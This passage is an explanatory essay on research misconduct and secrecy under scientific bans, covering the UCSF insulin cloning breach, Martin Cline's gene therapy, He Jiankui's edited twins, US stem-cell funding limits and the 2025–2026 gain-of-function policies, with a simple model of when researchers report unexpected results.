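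### The San Francisco insulin team

By January 1977 NIH had certified only two plasmids for experiments with mammalian DNA. At the University of California, San Francisco, the laboratories of William Rutter and Howard Goodman were trying to clone the rat insulin gene, a step towards making human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard group under Walter Gilbert was trying to clone the gene first. The San Francisco team wanted to use a newer plasmid, pBR322, which Boyer's laboratory had designed.

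In mid-January the NIH advisory committee provisionally approved the plasmid pBR322, but the director of NIH still had to certify it. Researchers in San Francisco heard by telephone only that it had been approved. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, told Rutter that he meant to start, and Rutter agreed without checking. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, used the same plasmid to clone the gene for rat growth hormone, which Cook-Deegan takes as a sign that the confusion was genuine.

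Ullrich and others on the team learned on 4 February that the plasmid was not certified. They made no new clones (bacteria carrying the inserted gene) but kept growing and examining the ones they had. The university's biosafety committee later wrote that there was "no satisfactory explanation" for this. On 1 March an NIH official told Goodman directly that nobody could use pBR322 yet. The next day Ullrich confirmed that the clones contained the insulin gene. Rutter heard about the problem on 4 March.

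In mid-March Rutter telephoned DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science. Rutter later testified that the aim was "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The two agreed that the team would destroy the clones and make no formal report. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March according to the university's report, but on 5 March according to letters that Rutter and Goodman exchanged that month. According to the same letters, the team kept the purified DNA. In court both men testified that they had destroyed the DNA too, but the judge didn't believe them.

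The university's biosafety committee had still heard nothing. Its chairman picked up a rumour in May from a technician in Rutter's laboratory and raised it at a meeting in June, but the committee did not learn enough to recognise a violation. Meanwhile, NIH had certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April, and on 9 May the team sent the journal Science an article that attributed its results to pMB9. The team announced its success at a press conference on 23 May, where Rutter and Goodman did not mention the breach.

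The breach became public because of Nicholas Wade, a reporter for Science. On 9 September he telephoned the NIH office in charge of the guidelines, whose director apparently first learned of the breach from the call. Wade's article appeared on 30 September. The office asked the university for an explanation on 11 October and received a written one two weeks later, about seven months after Rutter's call to Stetten. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the team had worked so fast under the guidelines when a group at Harvard was taking considerably longer.

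In November a Senate subcommittee questioned Rutter at hearings on whether recombinant DNA research needed a federal law. Rutter acknowledged the use of pBR322 but denied that commercial interests had motivated it or that the team's patent application relied on that work. The hearings put the breach and the delay in reporting it on the public record but did not settle what the team had done with the results. The university and NIH investigated and took no further action.

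More came out in a patent lawsuit between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly. In 1995 a federal judge, whose findings Cook-Deegan reprints, ruled that the team had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February and that the data in the Science article came from the pBR322 clones. Ullrich's notebook recorded pieces of insulin DNA with the same start and end points as the published ones. The expert who matched them, Gilbert, was an old rival of the team, but Ullrich also conceded that one of the published sequences was very unlikely to have turned up twice by chance. The judge also found that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate, because Goodman had begun talks with Lilly and the biotechnology company Genentech within days of learning of the violation.

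The judge held that the university could not enforce its patents. The Federal Circuit reversed that holding in *Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997) because naming the wrong plasmid would not have changed the patent examiner's decision. The court did not clear the team of using pBR322, which it said "appears to have been used".

The experiments do not seem to have endangered anyone. Tests completed in May 1977 showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and NIH certified it on 7 July.

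### Martin Cline's patients

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), later broke the rules deliberately. In May 1979 Cline asked the university's review board for permission to try gene therapy on people with inherited blood disorders. The recombinant DNA guidelines also covered the proposal, so Cline's team offered to cut the DNA into fragments, which would exempt the experiment. Cook-Deegan judges that this change made the treatment arguably more dangerous and less likely to work. Cline resisted outside review to keep the ideas from competitors, and the university let him reject direct rivals as reviewers. All four experts it consulted still thought the experiment was premature.

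In July 1980, while the board was still deciding, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. Both had thalassaemia, a disease in which the body makes too little working haemoglobin. He used intact recombinant DNA after assuring both patients and the Israeli hospital that he would not. The day after the last treatment, the UCLA board rejected the proposal.

Rumours spread among blood researchers. When an NIH ethicist called to ask about them, Cline denied having done the experiments. NIH wrote to the university in September, and the Los Angeles Times published the story in October. Cline then tried to persuade colleagues at UCLA to keep quiet about the recombinant DNA. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that the university had asked Cline to step down temporarily as a division chief during its investigation.

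Cline resigned as department head, and NIH ended several of his grants. For three years he also had to attach the investigators' report to applications for NIH money and for research on patients or recombinant DNA. According to a National Academies timeline, he was barred from NIH funding, but Cook-Deegan, who used NIH's files, describes these narrower penalties. The American rules on human subjects applied to his work abroad because they covered UCLA's researchers wherever they worked.

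The woman in Israel was hospitalized with a dangerous heart rhythm soon after the treatment. Cook-Deegan thinks iron overload from her disease was much more likely to be the cause than the experiment, although nobody could be certain. Both patients lived for more than a decade.

### Did the rules or the race cause the secrecy?

The San Francisco team and Cline each hid a breach of the rules, but neither is known to have hidden an accident. A breach can be serious even if no one is hurt. Neither case happened under the moratorium. The guidelines allowed the San Francisco team to clone the insulin gene, but not with the plasmid it chose.

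One reading is that the rules caused the secrecy. If plasmids had not needed certification, the choice of plasmid would have been a technical detail to print in the article. Goodman's notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The politics of that spring also made openness risky. Congress was considering two bills on recombinant DNA and would soon have more, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach could have led to a much stricter law. Even a suspected violation could interrupt a scientist's funding. Charles Thomas, a Harvard scientist who openly called the dangers imaginary, lost access to grants for recombinant DNA work for five months while investigators looked into missing paperwork. They found that his laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout.

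Competition may instead have caused the secrecy. If the team had stopped on 4 February, it would have had to wait ten weeks for pMB9 or five months for pBR322, and Gilbert's group might have won. Biologists also kept secrets from one another before there were any rules. According to one history that Fredrickson cites, Boyer's research partner made him promise not to discuss their current work at the 1973 conference. When Goodman refused to tell Lilly which plasmid the team had used, he may have been protecting a trade secret as well as hiding a violation.

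Competition better explains why the team kept using the clones, but the rules better explain why it then misstated where the data came from. Many laboratories faced the same rules and rivals, however, and Cook-Deegan knew of only two violations of the guidelines, by the San Francisco team and by Cline. Disclosure might also have harmed the team less than it feared. Cook-Deegan suggests that if the scientists had promptly reported an honest mistake, the public might have taken the report as proof that the system worked.

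The guidelines could still have discouraged people from reporting an accident. If someone on the San Francisco team had spilled a culture that February, an honest report would also have revealed the use of pBR322. Although its research was legal, the team would have had the same reason to hide a spill as a laboratory doing banned work. There is no evidence that such a spill happened.

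## Human cloning and gene-edited babies

The San Francisco insulin team broke a rule about how to do an experiment that was otherwise legal. Laws against human cloning and editing the genes of future children forbid the result itself, the birth of a child. A scientist who breaks them can't wait for the rules to change and then present the work as new, because the child's age would show when the work was done.

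### Cloning after Dolly

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult ewe. They had removed the nucleus from an egg and fused the egg with a cell from the ewe's udder. Another ewe carried the embryo to term. Reproductive cloning would use the same method to make a baby. Research cloning stops at an early embryo, from which scientists take stem cells that can grow into any type of tissue.

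UNESCO declared reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity in November 1997, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. Australia banned all human cloning in 2002, according to The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws*, and loosened the ban in 2006 to allow research cloning. Chinese guidelines of 2003 prohibited research on reproductive cloning but set no penalty, according to the Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018). The US Congress never passed a ban, although several states have.

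Attempts at a worldwide ban failed because governments agreed about cloned babies but not about cloning embryos for research. In March 2005 the United Nations (2005) adopted a Declaration on Human Cloning instead of a treaty, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit "all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity", but it is not binding. Britain voted against it because it did not explicitly allow research cloning, and Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reported that countries where such research was legal expected to continue it.

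By then several people had claimed to be cloning babies. In December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. The company was linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created life on Earth. Clonaid soon claimed more births, but nobody has ever verified any of them, including Eve's. It never let independent scientists compare a child's DNA with that of the person supposedly cloned, a simple test that would have settled the matter. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos also announced cloning projects, but they produced no cloned child.

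Bans may have helped prevent the birth of a cloned baby, but technical difficulty was probably more important. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs. A Chinese team reported the first monkeys cloned by this method in 2018, with two live births after transferring embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. A human project with similar odds would need dozens of women, any of whom might reveal it. Demand is also weak, since most infertile couples can use ordinary fertility treatment or donors. And the doctors best able to attempt cloning would have risked their careers, even where it was legal.

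China offers a rough test of these explanations. Its 2003 guidelines prohibited both research on reproductive cloning and putting genetically modified embryos into a woman's body, with no penalties for either. Someone is known to have broken the rule on modified embryos, but nobody is known to have broken the rule on cloning. The law was about equally weak in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Editing an embryo adds one step to a routine fertility treatment, while cloning replaces fertilisation with a procedure that usually fails.

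A secret birth is still possible. The parents of a cloned child would have good reason to keep quiet, even if the people who made the child wanted fame.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Children edited as embryos can pass the changes on to their descendants.

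Chinese rules allowed scientists to edit human embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days but not to start a pregnancy with them. Besides the 2003 guidelines, the health ministry's standards for fertility clinics prohibited genetically manipulating embryos for reproduction. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* traces the ministry's 2003 restrictions to an earlier experiment, in which a team including the fertility doctor John Zhang transferred nuclei between eggs and made a woman in China pregnant with triplets. None of the fetuses survived.

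The penalties were light. According to the Library of Congress, a medical institution that broke the fertility rules faced a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300), and the people responsible faced administrative punishment. Making a gene-edited baby was not a specific criminal offence, though lawyers thought a more general one might apply.

Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, reconstructed He Jiankui's experiment from interviews, messages and documents. He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV and tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to infect cells, to protect their children from catching HIV later in life. The fathers were already unlikely to infect their children, because the clinic would wash the virus from their sperm.

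In March 2017 He Jiankui applied to a private hospital in Shenzhen for ethics approval. The form bore seven signatures, but the hospital later said that its committee had never met to discuss the application and that the signatures were probably forged. A government inquiry, quoted in *Making sense of it all*, found that the team had also sent healthy people to take blood tests in place of the couples, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. The court found that doctors had implanted embryos in two women without knowing the embryos had been edited, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*. Those doctors had no reason to watch for complications that editing might cause.

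### The people who knew

He Jiankui was much more open with colleagues. Ryan Ferrell, his publicist, listed about 60 people outside the project who knew about or suspected it before it became public. Cohen reports that they included American and Chinese scientists, business executives and at least one Chinese politician.

Some scientists who knew about He Jiankui's experiment objected strongly. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician, spent at least half an hour in early 2018 explaining why it was wrong and assumed that the argument had worked, but the trial was already under way. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, warned that the experiment put the child's health at risk. When news of the pregnancy came in April 2018, Mello replied with good wishes but asked to hear no more about it. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui at Stanford and earlier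 advised against the project, called the pregnancy "quite an achievement".

None of these people is known to have raised a public alarm. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who had also tried to stop the experiment, said afterwards that people had been unsure what to do. There was no obvious authority to call, especially for those outside China, and someone who believed that He Jiankui had ethics approval might have thought there was nothing to report. Stanford later cleared Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus of wrongdoing. The role of Michael Deem, He Jiankui's doctoral adviser at Rice University, is still disputed. Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* cites a report by the news outlet STAT that Deem regularly received data from the trial. Deem denies this through lawyers.

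These colleagues faced no legal penalty under the ban but still kept the secret. Loyalty, doubt about the facts and reluctance to get involved can keep people quiet about forbidden work, just as fear of prosecution can.

### A secret with an end date

He Jiankui meant to announce the result. He first planned to do it around 20 November 2018, but his staff and Quake wanted him to wait until a scientific journal published it. The new plan was for a paper and an exclusive Associated Press story to appear a month or two after an international meeting on gene editing in Hong Kong. But He Jiankui had posted a description of the trial in an official Chinese registry, where the journalist Antonio Regalado found it. Regalado broke the story on 26 November, the day before the meeting.

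Until then, He Jiankui had expressed only caution in public. In January 2017 he told a meeting in California that making gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later, he applied for ethics approval for his experiment. That July, when volunteers had already enrolled, he warned at another conference that "a single case of failure may kill the entire field".

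Someone who believes that has a strong reason to hide a failure. He Jiankui's first attempt to transfer an edited embryo failed, and outsiders did not hear about it at the time. The announcement came after twins were born alive. If they had been stillborn or seriously ill, he might have said nothing, and only the people he had confided in would have known there was anything to investigate.

### What is known about the children

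The twins, whom He Jiankui called Lulu and Nana, were born in October 2018. According to the data he presented in Hong Kong, the edit changed both copies of the gene in one girl but only one copy in the other, so the second girl would not be protected from HIV. A second woman was pregnant at the time. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) confirmed that a third child had been born.

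He Jiankui has told reporters that the children are healthy, but no independent doctor is known to have published an examination of them. This is partly because of the original secrecy, but the parents also have a right to privacy, and identifying a child would reveal that the father has HIV. The Chinese authorities also released few details of their investigation. When Cohen wrote in 2019, they had published nothing about the twins' health or the third pregnancy. The university had asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place. So even after the experiment became known, outsiders could not learn whether it had caused harm.

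### The sentence and the new law

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum fine for an institution under the fertility rules. One colleague was sentenced to two years and another received a suspended sentence of 18 months. All three pleaded guilty to practising medicine illegally. None of them was a licensed doctor, and the charge might not have applied if they had been. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* puts the maximum sentence for similar conduct at 10 years in Britain and 20 in France.

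China then made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. Offenders have faced up to seven years in prison since March 2021, China Daily reported. The government also tightened ethical review, and Zhong Lun's *Regulatory Compliance* describes further rules, in effect since May 2026, on clinical research with new techniques, including gene editing. Nobody has publicly reported the birth of another gene-edited baby in China since the law changed. That could mean that the law works, that few people wanted to repeat He Jiankui's experiment, or that someone did repeat it and kept it secret.

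### Ban, weak ban or ambition?

Fear of punishment is a poor explanation for the secrecy. The formal penalties were small, and He Jiankui seems to have expected praise, or at least forgiveness. He planned to identify himself as the person responsible, and he discussed the timing of the announcement with someone he called "Mayor Xie", whom two people close to him identified as a district deputy mayor. At dinner in Hong Kong, he told the organisers that he had met all the criteria in two expert reports on embryo editing.

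The ban did give He Jiankui a reason to deceive the hospital. An honest application would probably have ended the project, because the hospital could not lawfully have agreed to the pregnancies. This differs from the earlier model, in which a researcher compares the penalty for reporting an accident with the penalty for hiding it. He Jiankui needed to hide the work only until the children were born, when nobody could stop it. A heavier penalty might have deterred him, but if it hadn't, it would also have given him a reason to stay silent after the births.

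Ambition explains why He Jiankui took the risk and why he wanted the world to know. The court said he and his colleagues had acted for fame and profit. According to China Daily, it also found that he began the project after learning of its commercial possibilities. Ambition may also explain some of the secrecy. Steve Lombardi, a consultant who was arranging meetings with investors, thought He pulled out in January 2018 because he wanted to make a splash. But he would not have needed stand-ins for blood tests just to make a dramatic announcement.

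The weak ban probably made the experiment more likely, though experts disagree about how much. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, argues that scientific leaders failed to draw a clear enough line. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies wrote that trials "might be permitted" under strict conditions. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who co-wrote that report, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui.

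Another scientist who wanted to edit embryos, the Russian geneticist Denis Rebrikov, openly proposed using the technique to prevent inherited deafness. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025), he has not gone ahead because the Russian authorities have not approved it. Both scientists faced official opposition to the same kind of work, but only the first is known to have gone ahead in secret.

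### American limits on stem-cell research

Researchers who dislike a rule can also move their work or find another source of money. The best measurements of this come from a dispute over human embryonic stem cells, which scientists first isolated in 1998. Obtaining them destroys an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory). Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money, but they had to keep that work separate from federally funded research.

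In *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) found 132 papers published from late 1998 to the end of 2004 that had used or created human embryonic stem cells. American output grew over this period but fell behind output elsewhere, and the gap after 2002 was statistically significant. American institutions were still entering the field, however, and made up 21 of the 50 institutions that published their first such paper in 2004. Owen-Smith and McCormick could not show that American policy caused the gap, because other countries' share of all science was also growing.

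To allow for that, Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries*, compared stem-cell research with other biology, including RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that also dates from 1998 but caused little controversy. Americans wrote 36% of the papers citing the first article on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 47% of those citing the first article on RNA interference and 46% of those citing a sample of other leading articles from 1998. Israel's share of stem-cell research was 6.5 times its share of the general sample, and Singapore's was 8.8 times. Britain, China and Australia also did better than expected, although China did so in RNA interference too, which suggests its growth had broader causes.

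Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tracked the change by counting, year by year, the papers that built on 16 early stem-cell articles, with American and foreign authors counted separately. They compared the trends with those for early articles on RNA interference. This difference-in-differences design uses RNA interference research to estimate what would have happened in stem-cell research without the policy.

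| Period | American stem-cell output relative to the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically detectable. Leading universities recovered almost completely, but other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, which suggests that some scientists avoided the limits by collaborating with researchers in countries with looser rules.

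The policy probably did not cause all of the early fall. Bush announced it in August 2001, too late to affect most papers published that year. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop in 2001 partly to scientists' uncertainty after the 2000 election about what the new government would allow. Some researchers may also have switched to animal or adult stem cells, which the limits did not cover.

The figures also don't show how many projects moved abroad. The studies counted papers and did not follow individual scientists, so some of the gap may reflect new work that other governments paid for. President Obama lifted the main restriction in 2009, yet *The race is on* found that American output slowed between 2008 and 2010 and fell in the final year, while foreign output grew. Some of those papers would have come from projects begun under the old rules, and the countries that had invested in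 the field were unlikely to give up their lead.

Levine suggests that some American research may have moved into private companies, which have less reason to publish. A funding ban can therefore leave outsiders knowing less about a field even if nobody in it is breaking the law.

### Embryo-editing companies since 2025

American law goes further on gene-edited babies than it did on stem cells. Since 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve clinical trials of gene therapy, from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with edited embryos. Soon after the news about He Jiankui, MIT Technology Review reported that American researchers had been looking for laboratories in China where they could do work they couldn't do at home.

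Fertility doctors had crossed borders before. John Zhang, whose work preceded China's 2003 restrictions, later used DNA from a donor's egg to help create a "three-parent baby", and carried out the procedure in Mexico because American rules did not allow it. In 2017 He Jiankui considered starting a company for "genetic medical tourism" in China or Thailand. The next year he and Zhang discussed opening a clinic together and met officials in Hainan, a Chinese province that hoped to attract medical tourists. Zhang said he had nothing to do with the edited babies.

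In 2025 reporters identified three American companies interested in editing embryos for pregnancies. Two soon closed, Bootstrap Bio in California late that year and Manhattan Genomics in New York in March 2026. The Center for Genetics and Society carried a report that blamed money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, has since started another company, Origin Genomics, according to Undark (2026).

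The third company, Preventive, is based in San Francisco and has raised tens of millions of dollars. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, as Louisa Ghevaert Associates' *Preimplantation embryo gene editing* (2025) notes. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* reports that Preventive has looked for places to work abroad, including the United Arab Emirates. The company's founder, Lucas Harrington, says it is still doing preclinical research, the stage before any trial in people.

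A company that wants to move has few places to go where its work would be clearly legal. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which 70 had policies against starting pregnancies with edited embryos and none explicitly allowed it. Some countries had no clear policy, and others may change theirs. South Africa issued guidelines in 2024 that Zou and colleagues consider more encouraging than other countries' guidelines.

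Many scientists want a worldwide pause on making gene-edited babies. In 2019 a group including Emmanuelle Charpentier, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, called for a moratorium that would still allow laboratory research. In 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Neither call binds a company or a government. If Preventive or a successor ran a trial in the Emirates, local officials would decide which complications it had to report, and the FDA might never see the children's medical records, even if their parents were American.

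## Gain-of-function research from the 2014 pause to the 2026 funding ban

The US government limited stem-cell research through a funding ban. Since 2014 it has also used funding to restrict some gain-of-function research, this time for fear that an accident could start a pandemic.

Broadly defined, gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, which includes a lot of ordinary biology. Scientists have used it to make some flu vaccines, as well as viruses that kill cancer cells, according to Live Science's *Trump admin wants to curtail 'gain-of-function' research*. The controversy is about experiments that could make a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat. The virologist Michael Imperiale estimated in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide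 do the riskiest kind, a handful of them in the United States.

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) sets out the main arguments. Supporters think gain-of-function experiments show which mutations to watch for in nature and help develop vaccines. Opponents reply that other methods, such as computer modelling, could be as useful, and that an escaped virus could infect people far from the laboratory who never agreed to the risk.

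### The funding pause of 2014

The dispute began in 2011 over two NIH-funded studies of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. The researchers had altered the virus in ways that might let it spread among humans. Flu scientists voluntarily paused such work in early 2012, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention potentially exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax and shipped out a dangerous flu virus by mistake. Six vials of smallpox virus also turned up in an unsecured NIH storage room. These incidents did not involve gain-of-function research, but they helped persuade the White House to act.

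In October 2014 the U.S. government paused new federal funding for projects likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more contagious. Under NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgent for public health or national security. The government also asked scientists who already had federal money for such work to stop it voluntarily.

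NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. Francis Collins, then NIH director, later put the number of affected projects at 21 and said 10 had received exemptions. Five of the exempted projects were on flu and five were on MERS, according to TheBlaze (2017).

The pause also delayed work that posed little danger. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Undark that he had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu, although he was not proposing to create a new virus. Christopher Brooke, at the University of Illinois, lost a few months on a grant for work on a flu strain he describes as low-risk.

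### Case-by-case review

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), introduced a review system. If a proposal seemed likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, an anonymous HHS panel weighed its risks and benefits before NIH could fund it. The system was closer to licensing than to a ban, but it applied only to research that HHS funded.

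Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. Funding agencies decided which proposals to send to the panel, so the low number could mean that few projects were dangerous, that the agencies referred too few, or that scientists avoided proposals that might need review. HHS did not publish figures on proposals that scientists withdrew after referral, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

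One scientist who went through the system described it anonymously to Undark. The scientist's team applied to NIH in February 2022 to study mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19. Expert reviewers thought the project was worth funding, but NIH sent it to the panel over the team's objections. The team spent hundreds of hours preparing documents, which it submitted in January 2024. In July the panel rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. The scientist said that people in the field "have no idea what's allowed and what's not".

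NIH and researchers also disagreed about when scientists needed to ask permission. In 2022 NIH rebuked Boston University for not asking before an experiment on the COVID-19 virus. The altered virus was less lethal to mice than the original strain, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022).

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy that would have expanded outside review and required more reporting of safety breaches. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of the government's approach, gave it an A minus and called it clearer than the old guidance. The policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

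### The 2025 order and the suspended projects

Trump's Executive Order 14292 directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other "countries of concern", and in countries with inadequate oversight. In the United States, agencies had to suspend such research at least until a new policy was ready. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write one, but the office took almost 15 months. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime.

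In June 2025 NIH gave scientists 13 days to identify any of their own projects that met the new definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. Scientists who reported a project could expect to lose their funding, at least temporarily.

NIH suspended 40 projects that July. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Some of the others studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, said that NIH's deputy director had written to the White House flagging 172 more awards for possible suspension.

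The list included almost no research on viruses, the order's main target. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who wants strict limits, told Britschgi that the officials in charge of virology grants had "simply nullified the executive order" by leaving out even obvious cases. NIH's leaders also complained, in a statement carried by OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that NIAID staff had identified possible projects and then "inappropriately" decided for themselves which ones qualified. The deputy director ordered the staff to submit the full list.

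If Ebright is right, a funding ban led officials to conceal research from their superiors. But the staff may have been applying an unclear definition as best they could, and the deputy director's longer list may have included harmless work. Either way, the dispute was about projects already in NIH's grant records, and nobody accused the staff of hiding an accident.

### The policy of July 2026

The new policy came out on 28 July 2026. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not fund research on a biological agent that could have serious consequences for society and that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes:

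1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life
2. weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
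7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The definition includes research that "achieves" one of these outcomes, so an experiment can become ineligible for funding because of a result nobody intended or expected.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that experts would expect to have a non-trivial chance of producing such an outcome. A new independent body must review these projects, and an agency can fund a project only after the review finds that it falls outside the prohibited category. The policy therefore combines a funding ban with a form of licensing.

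Before applying for money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project falls into either category, and an official at the university or company must certify the application. Each year, the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is in neither category ("negative attestations"), but the policy sets no minimum. A scientist who deliberately makes a false statement can lose federal funding and be ineligible for more life-science money for up to five years.

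Scientists must keep checking their work after they receive funding. If a project may have become prohibited research, its lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. The five-year penalty also applies to "failure to recognize and report" such a change, so a scientist can be penalized for overlooking the significance of a result as well as for hiding it. The institution can lose its funding too.

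The policy doesn't reduce the penalty for a scientist who reports promptly, or specify what happens to the project afterwards. If the agency agrees that the work is prohibited, it can't keep funding it in that form. Another clause permits the same five-year penalty for any failure to follow the policy. A scientist might worry that this includes producing a prohibited result by accident, although officials have discretion and may never use the clause that way.

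Another American law, the False Claims Act, offers a limited safe harbour. It penalises people who knowingly deceive the government to obtain money, and the policy requires grant agreements to make compliance a condition that matters to payment under the Act. Courts can normally award three times the government's losses, but may reduce this to twice for someone who discloses the violation within 30 days and cooperates. That could help a scientist who had lied on an application, but a scientist who was honest throughout still wouldn't know whether reporting a surprise would end the project.

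Privately funded work remains legal under the federal policy, although Florida restricted gain-of-function research in 2023. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must tell the government each year about any prohibited or potentially prohibited work they do with other funds. The government only encourages other institutions to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money later. These exceptions could matter. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that the private sector does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. The White House acknowledged that stopping all gain-of-function research would require new legislation. The policy also leaves purely computational work legal in most cases, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*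 (2026) reported that a government group would monitor the use of artificial intelligence in biology.

Many details depend on guidance that funding agencies were supposed to issue to research institutions within 120 days, a deadline that fell in the second half of November 2026. No agency appears to have published it by early December. Another clause of the 2026 policy gives agencies 180 days, so some guidance may not appear until January 2027. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the projects it paused in 2025 would remain paused until its own requirements were in place.

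### A researcher with an unexpected result

In the model from the first section, a researcher reports when *r* − *b* is less than *p* × *f*. Suppose a virologist with two years left on a federal grant finds that an altered virus spreads more easily than the original. Nobody has been exposed, so reporting brings no medical help and *b* is zero. Assume the penalty for hiding the result, if officials find out, is the full five years without federal funding.

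| What follows an honest report | Years of funding lost | Chance of discovery needed to make reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The project resumes after a six-month review | 0.5 | More than 10% |
| The agency ends the project | 2 | More than 40% |
| The agency imposes the full penalty | 5 | Reporting is never the cheaper choice |

The maximum audit rate of 25% falls between the first two thresholds. If the chance of discovery were 25%, the virologist would report in the first case and hide the result in the second. The missing guidance could therefore matter more than the size of the penalty.

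But the audit rate is a poor estimate of the chance that a hidden result will be discovered. Auditors would be checking statements that scientists made when they applied for money, before any unexpected result occurred. A colleague is more likely to reveal such a result, and the False Claims Act gives colleagues a financial reason to do so. It lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what the court awards.

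The simple model also leaves out what the virologist loses by staying silent. Hiding a result means giving up the credit for it, so the temptation to hide is probably strongest when a minor result would stop the project but wouldn't make a good paper. A researcher might also skip a test out of fear of the result. The penalty for failing to recognise prohibited work is presumably meant to discourage this, but it only works if somebody else finds out what the test would have shown.

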